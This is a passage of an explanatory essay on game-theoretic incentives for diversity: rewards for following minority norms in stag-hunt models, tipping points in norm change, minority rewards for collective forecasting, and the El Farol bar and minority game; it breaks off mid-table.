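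−0.3x − 0.15(1 − x),

which is negative whatever x is.

This reward would also eliminate the better norm where people already follow it. Without a reward, a population where everyone follows A is stable. With α = 0.5, its members earn 1.5 per meeting, but someone who switches to B earns 1.8. B therefore spreads until everyone follows it and earns 0, because two followers of B get nothing from either game.

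A stronger reward would not move the population to A either. Above α = 0.8 the two norms coexist, but only 11% follow A at α = 1. If A starts below one third, no value of α can raise its share to one third, because at that share the reward favors neither norm and B earns 0.2 more than A in the stag hunt.

A reward of the right size can carry A to the whole population only if the invasion barrier without a reward, δ/(δ + r), is lower than the share of A that the reward would produce by itself, δ′/(δ′ + r′). With the paper's values, the barrier is one sixth and the reward by itself would produce a share of one third, so the reward still favors A when A crosses the barrier. In the failed example, the barrier is two thirds, and the reward begins to disfavor A well before A reaches that share.

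Barriers may often be higher than one sixth. Berger, Efferson and Vogt (2021), in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, cite laboratory experiments in which groups making up 25–35% of a population established a new norm. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as the typical range. If the other values stayed the same, α would have to lie between 0.43 and 0.5 for a barrier of 30%, and no value of α would work for a barrier of 35%.

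The thresholds in those experiments are closely related to the invasion barrier, but they differ slightly because they concern people who are committed to the new norm, whereas anyone in the model can switch back. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) finds that once the share of committed cooperators in a large stag-hunt population exceeds the invasion barrier, everyone else is certain to come to cooperate.

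### Changing the proportions of the reward

The failure comes from the proportions of δ′ and r′, not the size of the reward, so the organizer could change those proportions. The most even-handed choice is to make δ′ and r′ equal, which gives everyone the same bonus for differing from a partner. The reward then favors whichever norm is in the minority and is neutral when each norm has half the population. By the test above, some bonus of this kind will spread A to the whole population if the barrier is below one half. If the barrier is above one half, such a bonus can spread B to everyone instead. An even-handed bonus therefore promotes whichever norm is easier to establish, which may not be the better one.

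In the failed example, the barrier is two thirds, so δ′ has to be more than twice r′. With δ′ = 0.75 and r′ = 0.25, A takes over for any α between about 0.53 and 0.8. But an organizer can't choose these proportions without knowing which norm is better and roughly how high the barrier is.

An organizer who knows that much could instead reward people for following A. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) covers flat rewards of this kind, which change the payoff gap by the same amount at every share. Any flat reward larger than δ would let A spread to everyone, and no reward would be too large. A diversity incentive is attractive because nobody has to decide in advance which norm people should follow. The failure case seriously weakens that argument, because an organizer who hasn't decided can't tell whether the incentive will help.

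The organizer could also reduce δ, the penalty for following A among people who don't. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) gives some reason to think that such penalties are often too high. In small laboratory societies, participants' preferences gradually changed so that an old norm became harmful. When participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

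In the failed example, cutting δ from 0.4 to 0.04 lowers the barrier from two thirds to one sixth without any reward. It also makes the original reward workable again, for α between 0.08 and 0.2. Lowering the penalty can't overshoot as a reward can, because it doesn't give anyone a reason to abandon A once A is common. But some barrier remains unless the penalty disappears completely.

Committed followers of A can move the population over the barrier without any change in payoffs, but a strong diversity incentive would largely cancel their effect. Huang and colleagues find that committed cooperators in a snow-drift game usually don't change the total level of cooperation, because everyone else cooperates less. At α = 1 in the original example, 44% of the population follows A. If 30% of people promised to follow A forever, the others would switch to B until the total was back at 44%. The committed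 group would raise the total only if it exceeded 44% of the population.

### People who don't all want the same thing

Lütz and colleagues give everyone the same payoffs, including the same reward for being different. In *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos, 2024), only some people enjoy being different, and most prefer to conform. People choose between two options based on which one they like better and what their neighbors in a social network are doing.

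Mittal and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone gradually comes to prefer the other option. If the pressure to conform is strong enough, the population can remain stuck with an option that nobody likes any more. Anticonformists leave it early, which reduces the pressure on their neighbors, and the conformists follow. More anticonformists make the change faster, but afterward some of them go back to the now unpopular option. There is therefore a best number of anticonformists, as there is a best range for α. A reward in that range eventually brings everyone to A, whereas people who always want to be different won't all settle on the same norm.

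The people in that simulation end up agreeing about which option is better. Helbing and Johansson instead study two groups that prefer different norms, such as wearing swimsuits at the beach or going naked, but care even more about fitting in. In most of their stag-hunt simulations, everyone ends up following one group's preferred norm. Separate norms survive only if the groups are about equally powerful and start out about equally attached to their own norms. Lütz and colleagues acknowledge that they leave such cases out and assume a norm that is best for everyone.

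Even people who agree about the better norm may differ in how much they lose by adopting it early. Berger and colleagues warn that models with identical people can make social change seem easier than it is. In their model, people differ in how much they care about others being better or worse off, and the same intervention can change a norm, do very little or produce a backlash.

The model of Lütz and colleagues shows how much this can matter. With r = 0.5, r′ = 1 and δ′ = 0.5 as before, and δ = 0.2 for everyone, a reward of α = 0.45 leads everyone to adopt A, while α = 0.3 leaves a barrier of 20%. Now suppose that δ is 0.1 for half of the population and 0.3 for the other half, with the same average, and that each person chooses whichever norm gives them the higher payoff.

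At α = 0.3, the low-cost half adopts A whatever the others do. The other half needs at least 43% of the population to follow A, and 50% now do, so they adopt it too. At α = 0.45, the low-cost half again adopts A, but the other half now needs 60%, so the change stops halfway. The larger reward does worse because A's share has passed one third, above which the reward favors B. Differences between people can therefore make the better norm easier or harder to reach, and an organizer who knew only the average cost would choose the wrong reward.

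## Rewarding a minority norm: several groups, small groups and ending the reward

Someone who tries out a new norm among friends still has to deal with colleagues and relatives who follow the old one. The full model of Lütz and colleagues includes this pressure from other groups. Each person has one "focus group", comparable to close friends and trusted contacts, and also interacts with some of the other groups. People follow the same norm and play the stag hunt in all of their groups, but they receive the diversity incentive only in the focus group.

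### One reward against several groups

Suppose there are n groups, and each person is connected to any group other than their own with probability q. The average number of groups in which a person plays the stag hunt is then

q̃ = 1 + q(n − 1).

If A is equally common in every group, its advantage over B is

x(q̃r − αr′) + (1 − x)(αδ′ − q̃δ).

This is the single-group formula with the stag hunt counted q̃ times and the reward counted once. A therefore takes over from any starting share when

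q̃δ/δ′ < α < q̃r/r′.

With the paper's values, the reward α must be between 0.2 and 0.5 times the number of groups a person belongs to. For someone in ten groups, it must be between 2 and 5.

If α stays at 1, the outcome depends on how many groups people have.

| Groups per person, q̃ | What happens to A when α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Settles at 44% |
| 1.5 | Settles at 58% |
| Between 2 and 5 | Spreads to everyone |
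| 7 | Needs more than 7% to spread |
| 10 | Needs more than 11% to spread |

A few outside ties therefore help A. A reward that is too strong for people with one group is about right for people with three, because the extra stag hunts make matching the others worthwhile once A is common. With too many ties, the pressure to conform outweighs the reward.

Lütz and colleagues simulated 10,000 people in ten groups, with 10% following A at the start and α = 1. A did best when people belonged to a moderate number of groups, and it disappeared when they were highly connected. This roughly matches the formula, under which a 10% start is no longer enough once people belong to more than 8.75 groups.

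The formula assumes that every group has roughly the same share of A. Lütz and colleagues show that the shares move toward each other when payoff differences only weakly influence whom people copy. When the influence is strong, the evidence for the formula comes from the simulations.

They also placed people on a square grid, where each person played the stag hunt with everyone within one radius and was rewarded for differing from people within a smaller radius. The results were very similar. In one set of simulations the radii were 20 and 4, so the stag hunt covered about 25 times the area. If that ratio corresponds to q̃, the reward would have to be between roughly 5 and 12.5. Even the smaller radius includes dozens of people, whereas the grid that hurt cooperation in the plain snow-drift game gave each player only four neighbors.

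### Small groups

In a small population, chance eventually leaves everyone following A or everyone following B, whatever the payoffs, and copying alone can't bring back a norm that nobody follows. Lütz and colleagues therefore warn that their averages have a different meaning for small populations. An average of 0.6 means that 60% of the simulated populations ended up entirely A and the rest entirely B, not that 60% of the people in each population followed A. These simulations started with only 1% of people following A, and A still did best when people had a moderate number of groups.

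Small groups also put A at a systematic disadvantage. Lütz and colleagues don't report the following calculation, but it uses the model's payoffs. In a single group of ten people with α = 0.35, the middle of the range in which A should win, a lone follower of A meets only followers of B and earns 0.075. Each of the other nine meets that person one time in nine and earns 1.2 from the meeting, for an average of 0.133. The follower of A would earn nothing by switching to B, so A is the better choice for that person. But the followers of B earn more, so people who copy higher earners will tend to choose B.

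A lone follower of A earns more than the others only if the group has at least 18 people. The modified reward described earlier, which pays people only when they differ, lowers that minimum to 13 because the others gain less from having a single follower of A among them. In a large population, the modification has no effect.

### What happens when the reward ends

If everyone follows A when the reward ends, A persists, because anyone who went back to B would lose r in each stag hunt. The organizer can end the reward sooner, because with the paper's values A spreads without help once its share is above one sixth. This barrier is the same for any number of groups, since additional groups multiply r and δ by the same factor. If the reward ends before A reaches the barrier, B returns.

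An excessive reward leaves the population in a mixture of norms. Lütz and colleagues write in their 2022 preprint that the population is "not guaranteed" to move to the better norm once such a reward ends. In the abstract of the 2023 version, they write that the population can reach the better norm only if the incentive is turned off after the population has settled into the mixture. In a large, evenly mixed population, this works only if the mixture lies above the invasion barrier.

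Under an excessive reward, the ratio of A to B in the mixture is

(αδ′ − q̃δ) / (αr′ − q̃r).

At the barrier, the ratio of A to B is δ/r. The mixture lies above the barrier if

r(αδ′ − q̃δ) > δ(αr′ − q̃r).

Both sides contain −q̃rδ, which cancels, and dividing what remains by α leaves rδ′ > δr′, or

r/r′ > δ/δ′.

This is the same condition under which some range of rewards lets A take over. If such a range exists, the population moves to A after the reward ends, however excessive the reward was; otherwise it returns to B. The number of groups doesn't matter either.

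The result doesn't depend on the size of the reward. At the barrier, the two norms earn the same in the stag hunt, so only the reward gives either one an advantage, and a larger reward favors the same norm.

With the paper's values and one group, a reward of α = 1 holds A at 44%, and even an enormous reward would hold it above 33%. Both are well above the barrier of about 17%, so A takes over when the reward stops. In the failed example from the previous section, the barrier is 67% and a reward of α = 1 holds A at only 11%, so A dies out when the reward stops.

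Gradually reducing the reward leads to the same results. In the first case, A's share rises as α falls from 1, reaching 100% at α = 0.5. In the second, A's share falls, and A dies out once α drops below 0.8.

An organizer who is sure that a suitable range exists therefore doesn't need to know its upper limit, because a reward above that limit also works if it is later ended. This makes the preprint's warning too pessimistic for large, well-mixed populations. But the organizer still has to know that the range exists, which depends on the same payoffs.

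The margin can also be very small. With δ = 0.24 and the other values unchanged, a reward of α = 1 holds A at 34.2%, and the barrier is 32.4%. In a group of 50, that difference is less than one person, so chance could decide the outcome. A small group may also have lost A altogether while the reward was still running, and then ending the reward changes nothing.

Uneven mixing can also lead groups to different norms. An average of 44% could mean that 80% follow A in half of the groups and 8% in the other half. If the two halves rarely meet, the first will move to A and the second will return to B. In the model, copying between groups tends to even out such differences, but real people often choose friends who already agree with them.

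### How many committed people it takes

No experiment appears to have had people play a stag hunt and receive snow-drift payoffs for differing. The closest experiments leave the payoffs unchanged and add people who never give up the new norm.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

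In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Some people switched during the game but eventually went back. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The two names were equally good, so a person should switch only if more than half of their partners use the new one. The invasion barrier is therefore one half, about twice the share of confederates that was enough. Centola and colleagues explain the lower figure with a model in which each person remembers about the last 12 partners and chooses the name that would have worked best with them. If 25% of partners use the new name, about one person in 70 will by chance remember a majority who did. That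 person switches, which makes everyone else more likely to remember such a majority. At 15%, only about one person in 1,500 remembers one, so the change rarely starts.

So the share of committed people needed to overturn a norm can be far below the invasion barrier, but it varies. Centola and colleagues say that 25% isn't universal, and their model gives a lower figure when people have shorter memories. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports estimates from 3.5% to 40%. In the simulations in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, the new norm never spread with less than 19% committed and always spread quickly above 25%. Between those figures, the delay before it spread depended heavily on how many of the uncommitted people were "explorers".

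The range is even wider among language models. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of models settle on a name and then added copies that always used another. The share of such copies needed to change the group's name ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. Names that a model already tended to choose were harder to displace, much as a higher payoff for the old norm raises the share needed to displace it in a stag hunt.

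With a diversity incentive of the right size, far fewer people could start the change, since even one follower of A can be enough in a large population. But Centola and colleagues' confederates didn't need to earn more than the others, and no organizer had to find the right reward.

### Copying, adding and paying

The people in Centola and colleagues' experiment saw only their own choice and their partner's, so they couldn't have copied whoever earned most. The model of remembered partners predicted 80% of their choices. These findings conflict with the imitation that Lütz and colleagues assume, but they don't undermine that study's main result. When the reward is in the right range, A is the better choice against a follower of either norm, so people who work out their best reply will adopt it even if nobody else has. They would also avoid the trap in the group of ten, where A fails only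 because people compare their earnings with others'.

The model also assumes that people respond to the sum of the reward and the social penalty for being different. An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues offers some support for this. A threshold model that compared the gain from change with the penalty for not conforming correctly predicted 96% of the time whether a group would abandon its norm.

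But changing payoffs isn't always enough to change a norm. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, reports an experiment around the 2020 US elections in which groups settled on a norm before the experimenters changed the incentives to favor another. Groups whose options had neutral labels formed a norm slowly but changed it quickly. When the same options were labeled with partisan images, groups formed a norm quickly, but the images then hindered the change, even though they had no effect on anyone's payoff. A reward calculated from payoffs alone could therefore be too small if people see the old norm as part of who they are.

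The organizer also has to fund the reward, which with one group and α = 1 means paying an average of 0.81 per person per meeting while the mixture lasts. People get 0.30 from the stag hunt itself. Overshooting and then stopping is therefore expensive if the organizer waits too long to stop, though it may be simple. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* finds that the cost of such schemes also varies drastically with how strongly people respond to differences in payoff.

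An organizer might save money by paying only some people. In *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 people with different preferences and looked for the cheapest way to get 90% of them to adopt a new option. Paying the people who already liked the option most was often cheapest. People with many connections could influence more people, but those connections also put them under more pressure to switch back to the old option. Paying well-connected people worked better when the model didn't let anyone switch back.

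When people mostly knew others with similar preferences, paying those who were already willing often failed to spread the change to the rest. Paying the most resistant people could then be cheaper, if the population favored the change on average. With a diversity incentive, the organizer doesn't need to know each person's preferences but has to pay many more people.

### When differences get in the way

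Lütz and colleagues present diversity as a way out of a bad norm. In *Diversity, tolerance, and the social contract* (Bruner, 2014), which also uses a stag hunt, diversity can be an obstacle. The two models involve different kinds of diversity. Lütz and colleagues model rewards for following different norms, while people in Bruner's model differ in a visible trait and use it to decide whom to trust.

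Each of Bruner's 100 simulated people has a trait and a tolerance level, both numbers between 0 and 1. A person hunts stag with a partner if the difference between their traits is smaller than the person's tolerance, and otherwise hunts hare. After ten hunts, people meet in pairs, and the one who earned less copies the other's trait and tolerance.

In all 1,000 simulations of the basic version, everyone ended up hunting stag, which is the better outcome. The first people to succeed happened to have similar traits and were only moderately tolerant. Very tolerant people did worse because they often hunted stag with someone who didn't trust them. Others copied the successful people's trait, which made it easier for them to work together, until the whole population had similar traits and had become less tolerant.

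Bruner then lets traits and tolerance change at random. Once everyone hunts stag, an intolerant person loses by refusing to cooperate with willing partners, and being slightly more tolerant has no disadvantage. In a simulation where only tolerance changed, average tolerance rose from 0.01 to 0.624 over 500 generations. If traits can change too, they gradually spread out again, so the population becomes both cooperative and diverse.

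This works less well when people can't easily change the trait, as with race or an accent. In simulations with random changes, 59% reached universal stag hunting when people who earned less copied the other person's trait 15% of the time, but 2% did when they copied it 5% of the time. In the abstract, Bruner calls a good social contract "a remote possibility" when traits are fixed, but that depends on the starting population. With no random changes and nobody who always hunts hare, making traits harder to copy only delayed cooperation, even when people copied them 20% of the time.

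Bruner also sketches how a population could move from one stag-hunt norm to a better one without a reward. Two people with very similar traits try the new norm with partners who resemble them and keep the old norm with everyone else. They gain when they meet each other and rarely lose by trying the new norm with someone who still follows the old one. Others then copy them, and the new norm spreads with the trait.

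The people in Lütz and colleagues' model must follow one norm in all of their groups, so the reward has to grow with the number of groups. If they could follow A among friends and B at work, a reward between 0.2 and 0.5 would establish A in the focus group, however many other groups they belonged to. But A would need some other way to spread beyond the focus groups, because people wouldn't follow it in their other groups.

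## Paying forecasters who are right when most are wrong

In Lütz and colleagues' model, the diversity incentive rewards people for following the rarer norm, whether or not it is better. Rewards for forecasting can be more selective, because events eventually show who was right. Mann and Helbing (2017) propose in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* that people be paid for a correct forecast only when most others got it wrong.

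A majority vote can be more accurate than any single voter if the voters rely on different evidence, since their mistakes then partly cancel out. But if people earn money for their own accuracy, each does best by consulting the most informative evidence. Soon everyone consults the same evidence, and the majority forecasts no better than one person.

### Many factors and one vote

Suppose people have to forecast whether national income will grow faster than usual next year. In Mann and Helbing's model, the answer depends on n factors. Each factor x_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and has a positive weight β_i that measures its importance. The outcome is

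Y = sign(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ),

so the answer is yes if the weighted sum is positive and no if it is negative.

Each person watches only one factor and votes the way it points. If a share ρ_i of the population watches factor i, the majority's forecast is

Ŷ = sign(ρ₁x₁ + ρ₂x₂ + … + ρₙxₙ).

The majority is always right if the share of people watching each factor is proportional to the factor's weight, because the two sums then have the same sign. But nobody in the model knows the weights. People copy others who earn more, so the shares follow replicator dynamics, and the reward determines the final shares.

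Mann and Helbing compare three rewards. They take the first two from *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012). The last row of the table shows what happens if people spread themselves evenly over the factors.

| Scheme | What a correct forecaster earns | Who watches what, with 10,000 factors | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rewards | A fixed amount | Almost everyone watches the strongest factor | About 51% |
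| Market rewards | An equal share of a fixed pot | Almost everyone watches the strongest 10% of factors | About 65% |
| Minority rewards | A fixed amount if fewer than half are right, otherwise nothing | People watch every factor, in proportion to its weight | Close to 100% |
| Even split | – | Equal numbers watch each factor | About 80% |

The 51% accuracy is calculated from the model's assumptions, and the other accuracies come from Mann and Helbing. They measure diversity by entropy, which is 13.3 bits for an even split over 10,000 factors. The shares in the table imply an entropy of about 13 bits under minority rewards, at most 10 under market rewards and close to zero under binary rewards.

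The schemes differ less when there are only a few factors, because one or two of them predict the outcome well by themselves. Accuracy under market rewards falls as the number of factors grows, and beyond about ten factors it is lower than with an even split. Under minority rewards, accuracy stays close to 100% however many factors there are. The starting point doesn't matter much, since the population reaches the same equilibrium even if half of it begins on the strongest factor.

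These results assume a very large population. When Mann and Helbing modeled smaller groups, minority rewards still outperformed the other schemes with up to ten times as many factors as people. That calculation assumes people work out their best reply rather than copy each other. Near-perfect accuracy requires many more people than factors.

### Why sharing the reward isn't enough

Market rewards are higher for people who use rarer evidence. Someone who is right along with 20% of the population earns four times as much as someone who is right along with 80%. Yet too many people watch the strongest factor.

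An example needs more than three factors to show why. With three, if the strongest outweighs the other two together, everyone may as well watch it. Otherwise any two outweigh the third, and all three deserve equal attention. Hong and colleagues therefore use four. In a simple version of their example, the strongest factor has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1 each, so the strongest points the wrong way only when all three weaker ones disagree with it.

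Suppose 40% of people watch the strongest factor and 20% watch each of the others, in proportion to the weights.

| Weaker factors that agree with the strongest | Probability | Whose forecast is right | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1/8 | Everyone's | 100% |
| Two | 3/8 | The strongest factor's watchers and two other groups | 80% |
| One | 3/8 | The strongest factor's watchers and one other group | 60% |
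| None | 1/8 | All three other groups | 60% |

Market rewards don't keep the population at this split, even though the majority is right every time. With a pot worth 1 per person, people who watch the strongest factor average (1 + 3/0.8 + 3/0.6)/8, or about 1.22, while those who watch a weaker one average about 0.85. People therefore switch to the strongest factor until 72% watch it, at which point everyone averages 1.

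At that point, only 28% of forecasters are right when the three weaker factors outvote the strongest, so the majority is wrong in those cases. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, the same as if everyone watched the strongest factor. The population still has some diversity, but too little to change any of the majority's forecasts.

Hong and colleagues also tried a larger bonus for rarity, dividing the reward by the square of the number of people who were right, but found only a small improvement. In the four-factor example, this rule would leave 57% of people on the strongest factor, and the majority would still be wrong one time in eight.

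Market rewards still did better than paying people only for their own accuracy. Hong and colleagues simulated 101 people and five equally important factors, each of which alone predicts the outcome 69% of the time. When people learned on their own, the majority was right 87% of the time with individual pay and 96% with market rewards. When they could also copy each other, the figures were 85% and 95%. In simulations with nine factors of varying importance, individuals were least accurate under the schemes that produced the most accurate majorities.

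### Being rare and being right

Minority rewards fix the problem in the four-factor example. While more than half of the population watches the strongest factor, those people earn nothing, because the majority is right whenever they are. People who watch a weaker factor earn 1 when all three weaker factors disagree with the strongest, which happens in one round in eight. Others copy them until the share watching the strongest factor falls to half. Once it is just below half, the majority is always right, so nobody earns anything and nobody has a reason to switch.

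The cutoff has to be one half. If the organizer paid correct forecasters only when fewer than 40% were right, the payments would stop once the strongest factor's share fell to 60%, and the majority would still be wrong one time in eight. Mann and Helbing tried cutoffs of 40% and 60%, and both reduced accuracy.

With many factors, fewer ways of dividing attention give the right answer every time, and the population moves toward shares proportional to the weights. In a supplement, Mann and Helbing show that if a few people move from one factor to another, the majority makes mistakes only when those two factors disagree and the outcome is very close. In those rounds, people who watch the factor that lost support are right and in the minority, so they earn more than those who watch the factor that gained support, who are wrong. This difference in earnings reverses the move. The proof doesn't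 cover every disturbance, so the general claim of stability rests partly on simulations.

Market and minority rewards both resemble the snow-drift game in that a kind of evidence can earn more because few people use it. The resemblance is close under market rewards, where the population settles into a stable mixture in which everyone earns the same, though a different mixture would be better for the group. Under minority rewards, rare evidence earns more only when it corrects a mistake. In the four-factor example with equal numbers on the weaker factors, forecasts are perfect when between 25% and 50% of people use the strongest factor, so neither kind of evidence earns more in that range.

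Under minority rewards, a dissenter who is wrong earns nothing but isn't penalized. This matters if people can choose how to vote as well as what to watch, which Mann and Helbing's model doesn't allow. Suppose 72% of people watch the strongest factor, and one person always votes against it. That person is right one time in eight and earns 1/8 on average, the same as someone who watches a weaker factor. If many people did this, they could grow to about half of the population and cancel the votes of those who follow the strongest factor. The result would be close to a game in which the smaller side wins regardless of the facts.

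A penalty for wrong dissent would discourage this. With a penalty of 0.2 for being wrong in the minority, someone who always opposes the strongest factor loses 0.05 per round on average. Someone who watches a weaker factor still gains 0.05, because they disagree with the majority less often and with better reason. The right penalty depends on the group's accuracy. In this example, a penalty above 1/3 would deter informed dissenters as well.

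Once minority rewards make the majority always right, nobody earns them, and real forecasters might stop following the evidence. Mann and Helbing avoid this in their simulations by holding the average payment constant. They expect real forecasters to move on to unsolved problems, which would be useful, but somebody may still have to watch the old ones.

All of these schemes need an outcome that someone can eventually check, so Mann and Helbing exclude matters of taste and questions whose answers nobody will discover. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) lists methods for paying experts when nobody can check their answers directly, including the Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction. These methods give experts a reason to report honestly what they already believe, whereas Mann and Helbing want to influence what people look at.

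### Credit for scientific discoveries

Philosophers of science had already considered how rewards might spread people over different approaches. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that scientists who want credit can divide their work among theories better than scientists who all pursue the most promising one.

Suppose ten scientists work on a research program with an 80% chance of success, and each is equally likely to get the credit, so each has an 8% chance of getting it. A lone scientist on a neglected program would have a 10% chance of success and credit, so a scientist who wants credit switches to that program. If the switch lowers the first program's chance of success only to 79%, and the two programs succeed independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 80% to about 81%.

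Michael Strevens developed the argument in 2003 to defend the priority rule, under which the first scientist to make a discovery gets the prestige and later ones get little or nothing. Making the same discovery again usually adds little for society, so rewarding the first discoverer encourages scientists to spread their efforts efficiently.

As with market rewards, though, the scientist's gain may not match the group's. If the first program's chance fell to 76% when the tenth scientist left, the scientist would still switch, but the chance of at least one success would fall to about 78%. The scientist also has to know how many people work on each program and its chance of success. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* page, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes the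 results qualitatively.

Another objection, from Romero (2017) in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, is that the defense of the priority rule assumes that findings will replicate, while the rule itself discourages scientists from trying to replicate them. The LessWrong post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* adds that scientists who want credit may be tempted to commit fraud, although the risk to their reputations gives them a reason not to. Minority rewards would have the same weakness if they paid for surprising findings before anyone had confirmed them.

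### Evidence from people and markets

Mann and Helbing called for experiments on how people respond to minority rewards. Related experiments have compared individual pay with group pay. Bazazi (2019) reports that seeing other people's answers made a crowd less accurate, and that the effect depended on how people were paid. People paid for their own accuracy moved toward the group's average. When pay depended on the group's performance, answers became more diverse and the group became more accurate. *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that group pay made people rely less on what others were doing.

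These findings support the claim that individual pay encourages conformity, but they don't test Mann and Helbing's remedy. They also suggest the simpler alternative of paying everyone for the group's accuracy, which doesn't require the organizer to identify correct dissenters. But in a large group, each person affects the result so little that group pay gives them little reason to make an effort.

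Contests are another way to reward unusual forecasts. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research showing that forecasters who compete to be the most accurate have a reason to misreport their beliefs by giving extra weight to information that only they have. Their forecasts are then less honest but also less alike, which can improve the combined forecast if the exaggeration reflects real information.

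A contest can also lead everyone to take the same risk. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* gives an example in which researchers choose between a safe method, which scores 1 or 7 with equal probability, and a risky one, which scores 0 or 20. Only those with the highest score, including ties, get paid. In the only equilibrium, they all choose the risky method. Adding researchers makes it more likely that at least one will score 20, which helps if the organizer needs a single excellent forecast. But having everyone use the same method doesn't provide the varied evidence that makes a majority accurate.

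Mann and Helbing conclude from their model that real financial and prediction markets probably neglect much useful evidence. The model is weak evidence for this because it gives each person one equal vote, whereas traders can bet more when they think the price is wrong. The Jerusalem Post describes a study which found that prediction markets get their accuracy from an informed minority rather than the average participant. The 65% figure therefore shows how one way of sharing a reward performs in a simple vote, but it is little evidence of how accurate real markets are.

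### When the factors interact

The model also assumes that each factor pushes the outcome in one direction, whatever the other factors are. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, examine what happens without this assumption. They start from a reward they call feedback, which pays each person

(own opinion) × (Y − Ŷ).

If opinions can only be +1 or −1, nobody gains or loses when the majority is right, but when it is wrong, people who were right gain 2 and everyone else loses 2. Copying depends only on differences in reward, so this scheme has the same effect as minority rewards. Wang and colleagues also let opinions vary in strength and let people be mistaken about which way a factor points. The population still learns to forecast almost perfectly, as long as the factors are simply added together.

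Feedback rewards fail when the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a medicine helps only patients who have exactly one of two genes. Knowing about one gene is useless without knowing about the other, so no weighted vote among people who each check one gene can be right for every patient. On problems of this kind, a population with feedback rewards did no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues solve this by dividing people into groups. Each group votes, and the majority of the groups decides. They also change the reward, so that people gain or lose only if their own opinion could have changed the result of their group's vote. With both changes, about 10,000 simulated people in 101 groups reached 92–97% accuracy on four problems with two factors, but neither change worked without the other.

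Harder problems need more layers, in which groups of groups also vote. With six interacting factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. But people then get paid only if they could have tipped the vote at every level below the final one. This happens less often with each added layer, so the population learns more slowly.

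## Crowds in which the smaller side wins

Mann and Helbing's minority rewards go to forecasters who are both outnumbered and right, while other games reward players just for being outnumbered. In these games, each player chooses one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win, so the only thing worth forecasting is what everyone else will do.

### The El Farol bar

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) poses a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week 100 people decide, without consulting each other, whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them do. They know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays home if they expect more.

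A forecast that everyone shares will turn out wrong. If all 100 people expect 30 to go, they all go, and if they expect 80, nobody does. A better forecasting method doesn't help, because everyone still gets the same number and makes the same decision. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) notes that this argument assumes nobody decides at random. If each person went with a probability of about 0.6, they could all correctly expect about 60 people. Fixed roles are another solution. If 59 regulars always went and the other 41 people never did, nobody would gain by changing, but nothing determines who the regulars are.

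Arthur gave each of 100 simulated people a random handful of simple rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "last week's number mirrored around 50". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. If 35 people came last week, someone using the first rule expects 35 and goes to the bar, while someone using the third expects 65 and stays home.

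Attendance never settled, but it averaged 60. If most of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, few people would come, and rules that predicted low numbers would start to look accurate. At any time about 60% of the rules in use predicted fewer than 60 people, though the membership of this group kept changing. If everyone had the same set of rules, a case Arthur leaves to the reader, the same rule would look best to everyone, and attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

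An average attendance of 60 is a weak sign of success, and the size of the swings around it is more informative. If all 100 people came in 60% of weeks and nobody came in the rest, the average would still be 60, but nobody would ever have a good evening. Challet's *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that even "zero-intelligence" agents, which behave like simple automata, reach the right average.

### The minority game

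*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the bar problem into the minority game. In each round, each of N players, where N is odd, chooses side A or B, and everyone on the smaller side gets a point. Players know only which side won in each of the last m rounds.

A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible history. If m is 3, there are 8 possible histories and 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. Each player gets a few tables at random, keeps track of how often each one would have won, and follows the one with the best record.

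Neither side is better in itself, as with the bread and cheese at the picnic. But here some players have to lose, because at most (N − 1)/2 can be in the minority. With 101 players, 50 win if the split is 51 to 50, and nobody wins if everyone chooses the same side.

Researchers measure this waste by the volatility. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and add them up to get the net vote. The volatility is the variance of the net vote divided by N. It equals 1 when everyone flips a fair coin, because each vote then has a variance of 1 and the variances of independent votes add up. If each side is equally likely to be the larger one, 101 players produce these values:

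| Split in every round | Net vote | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
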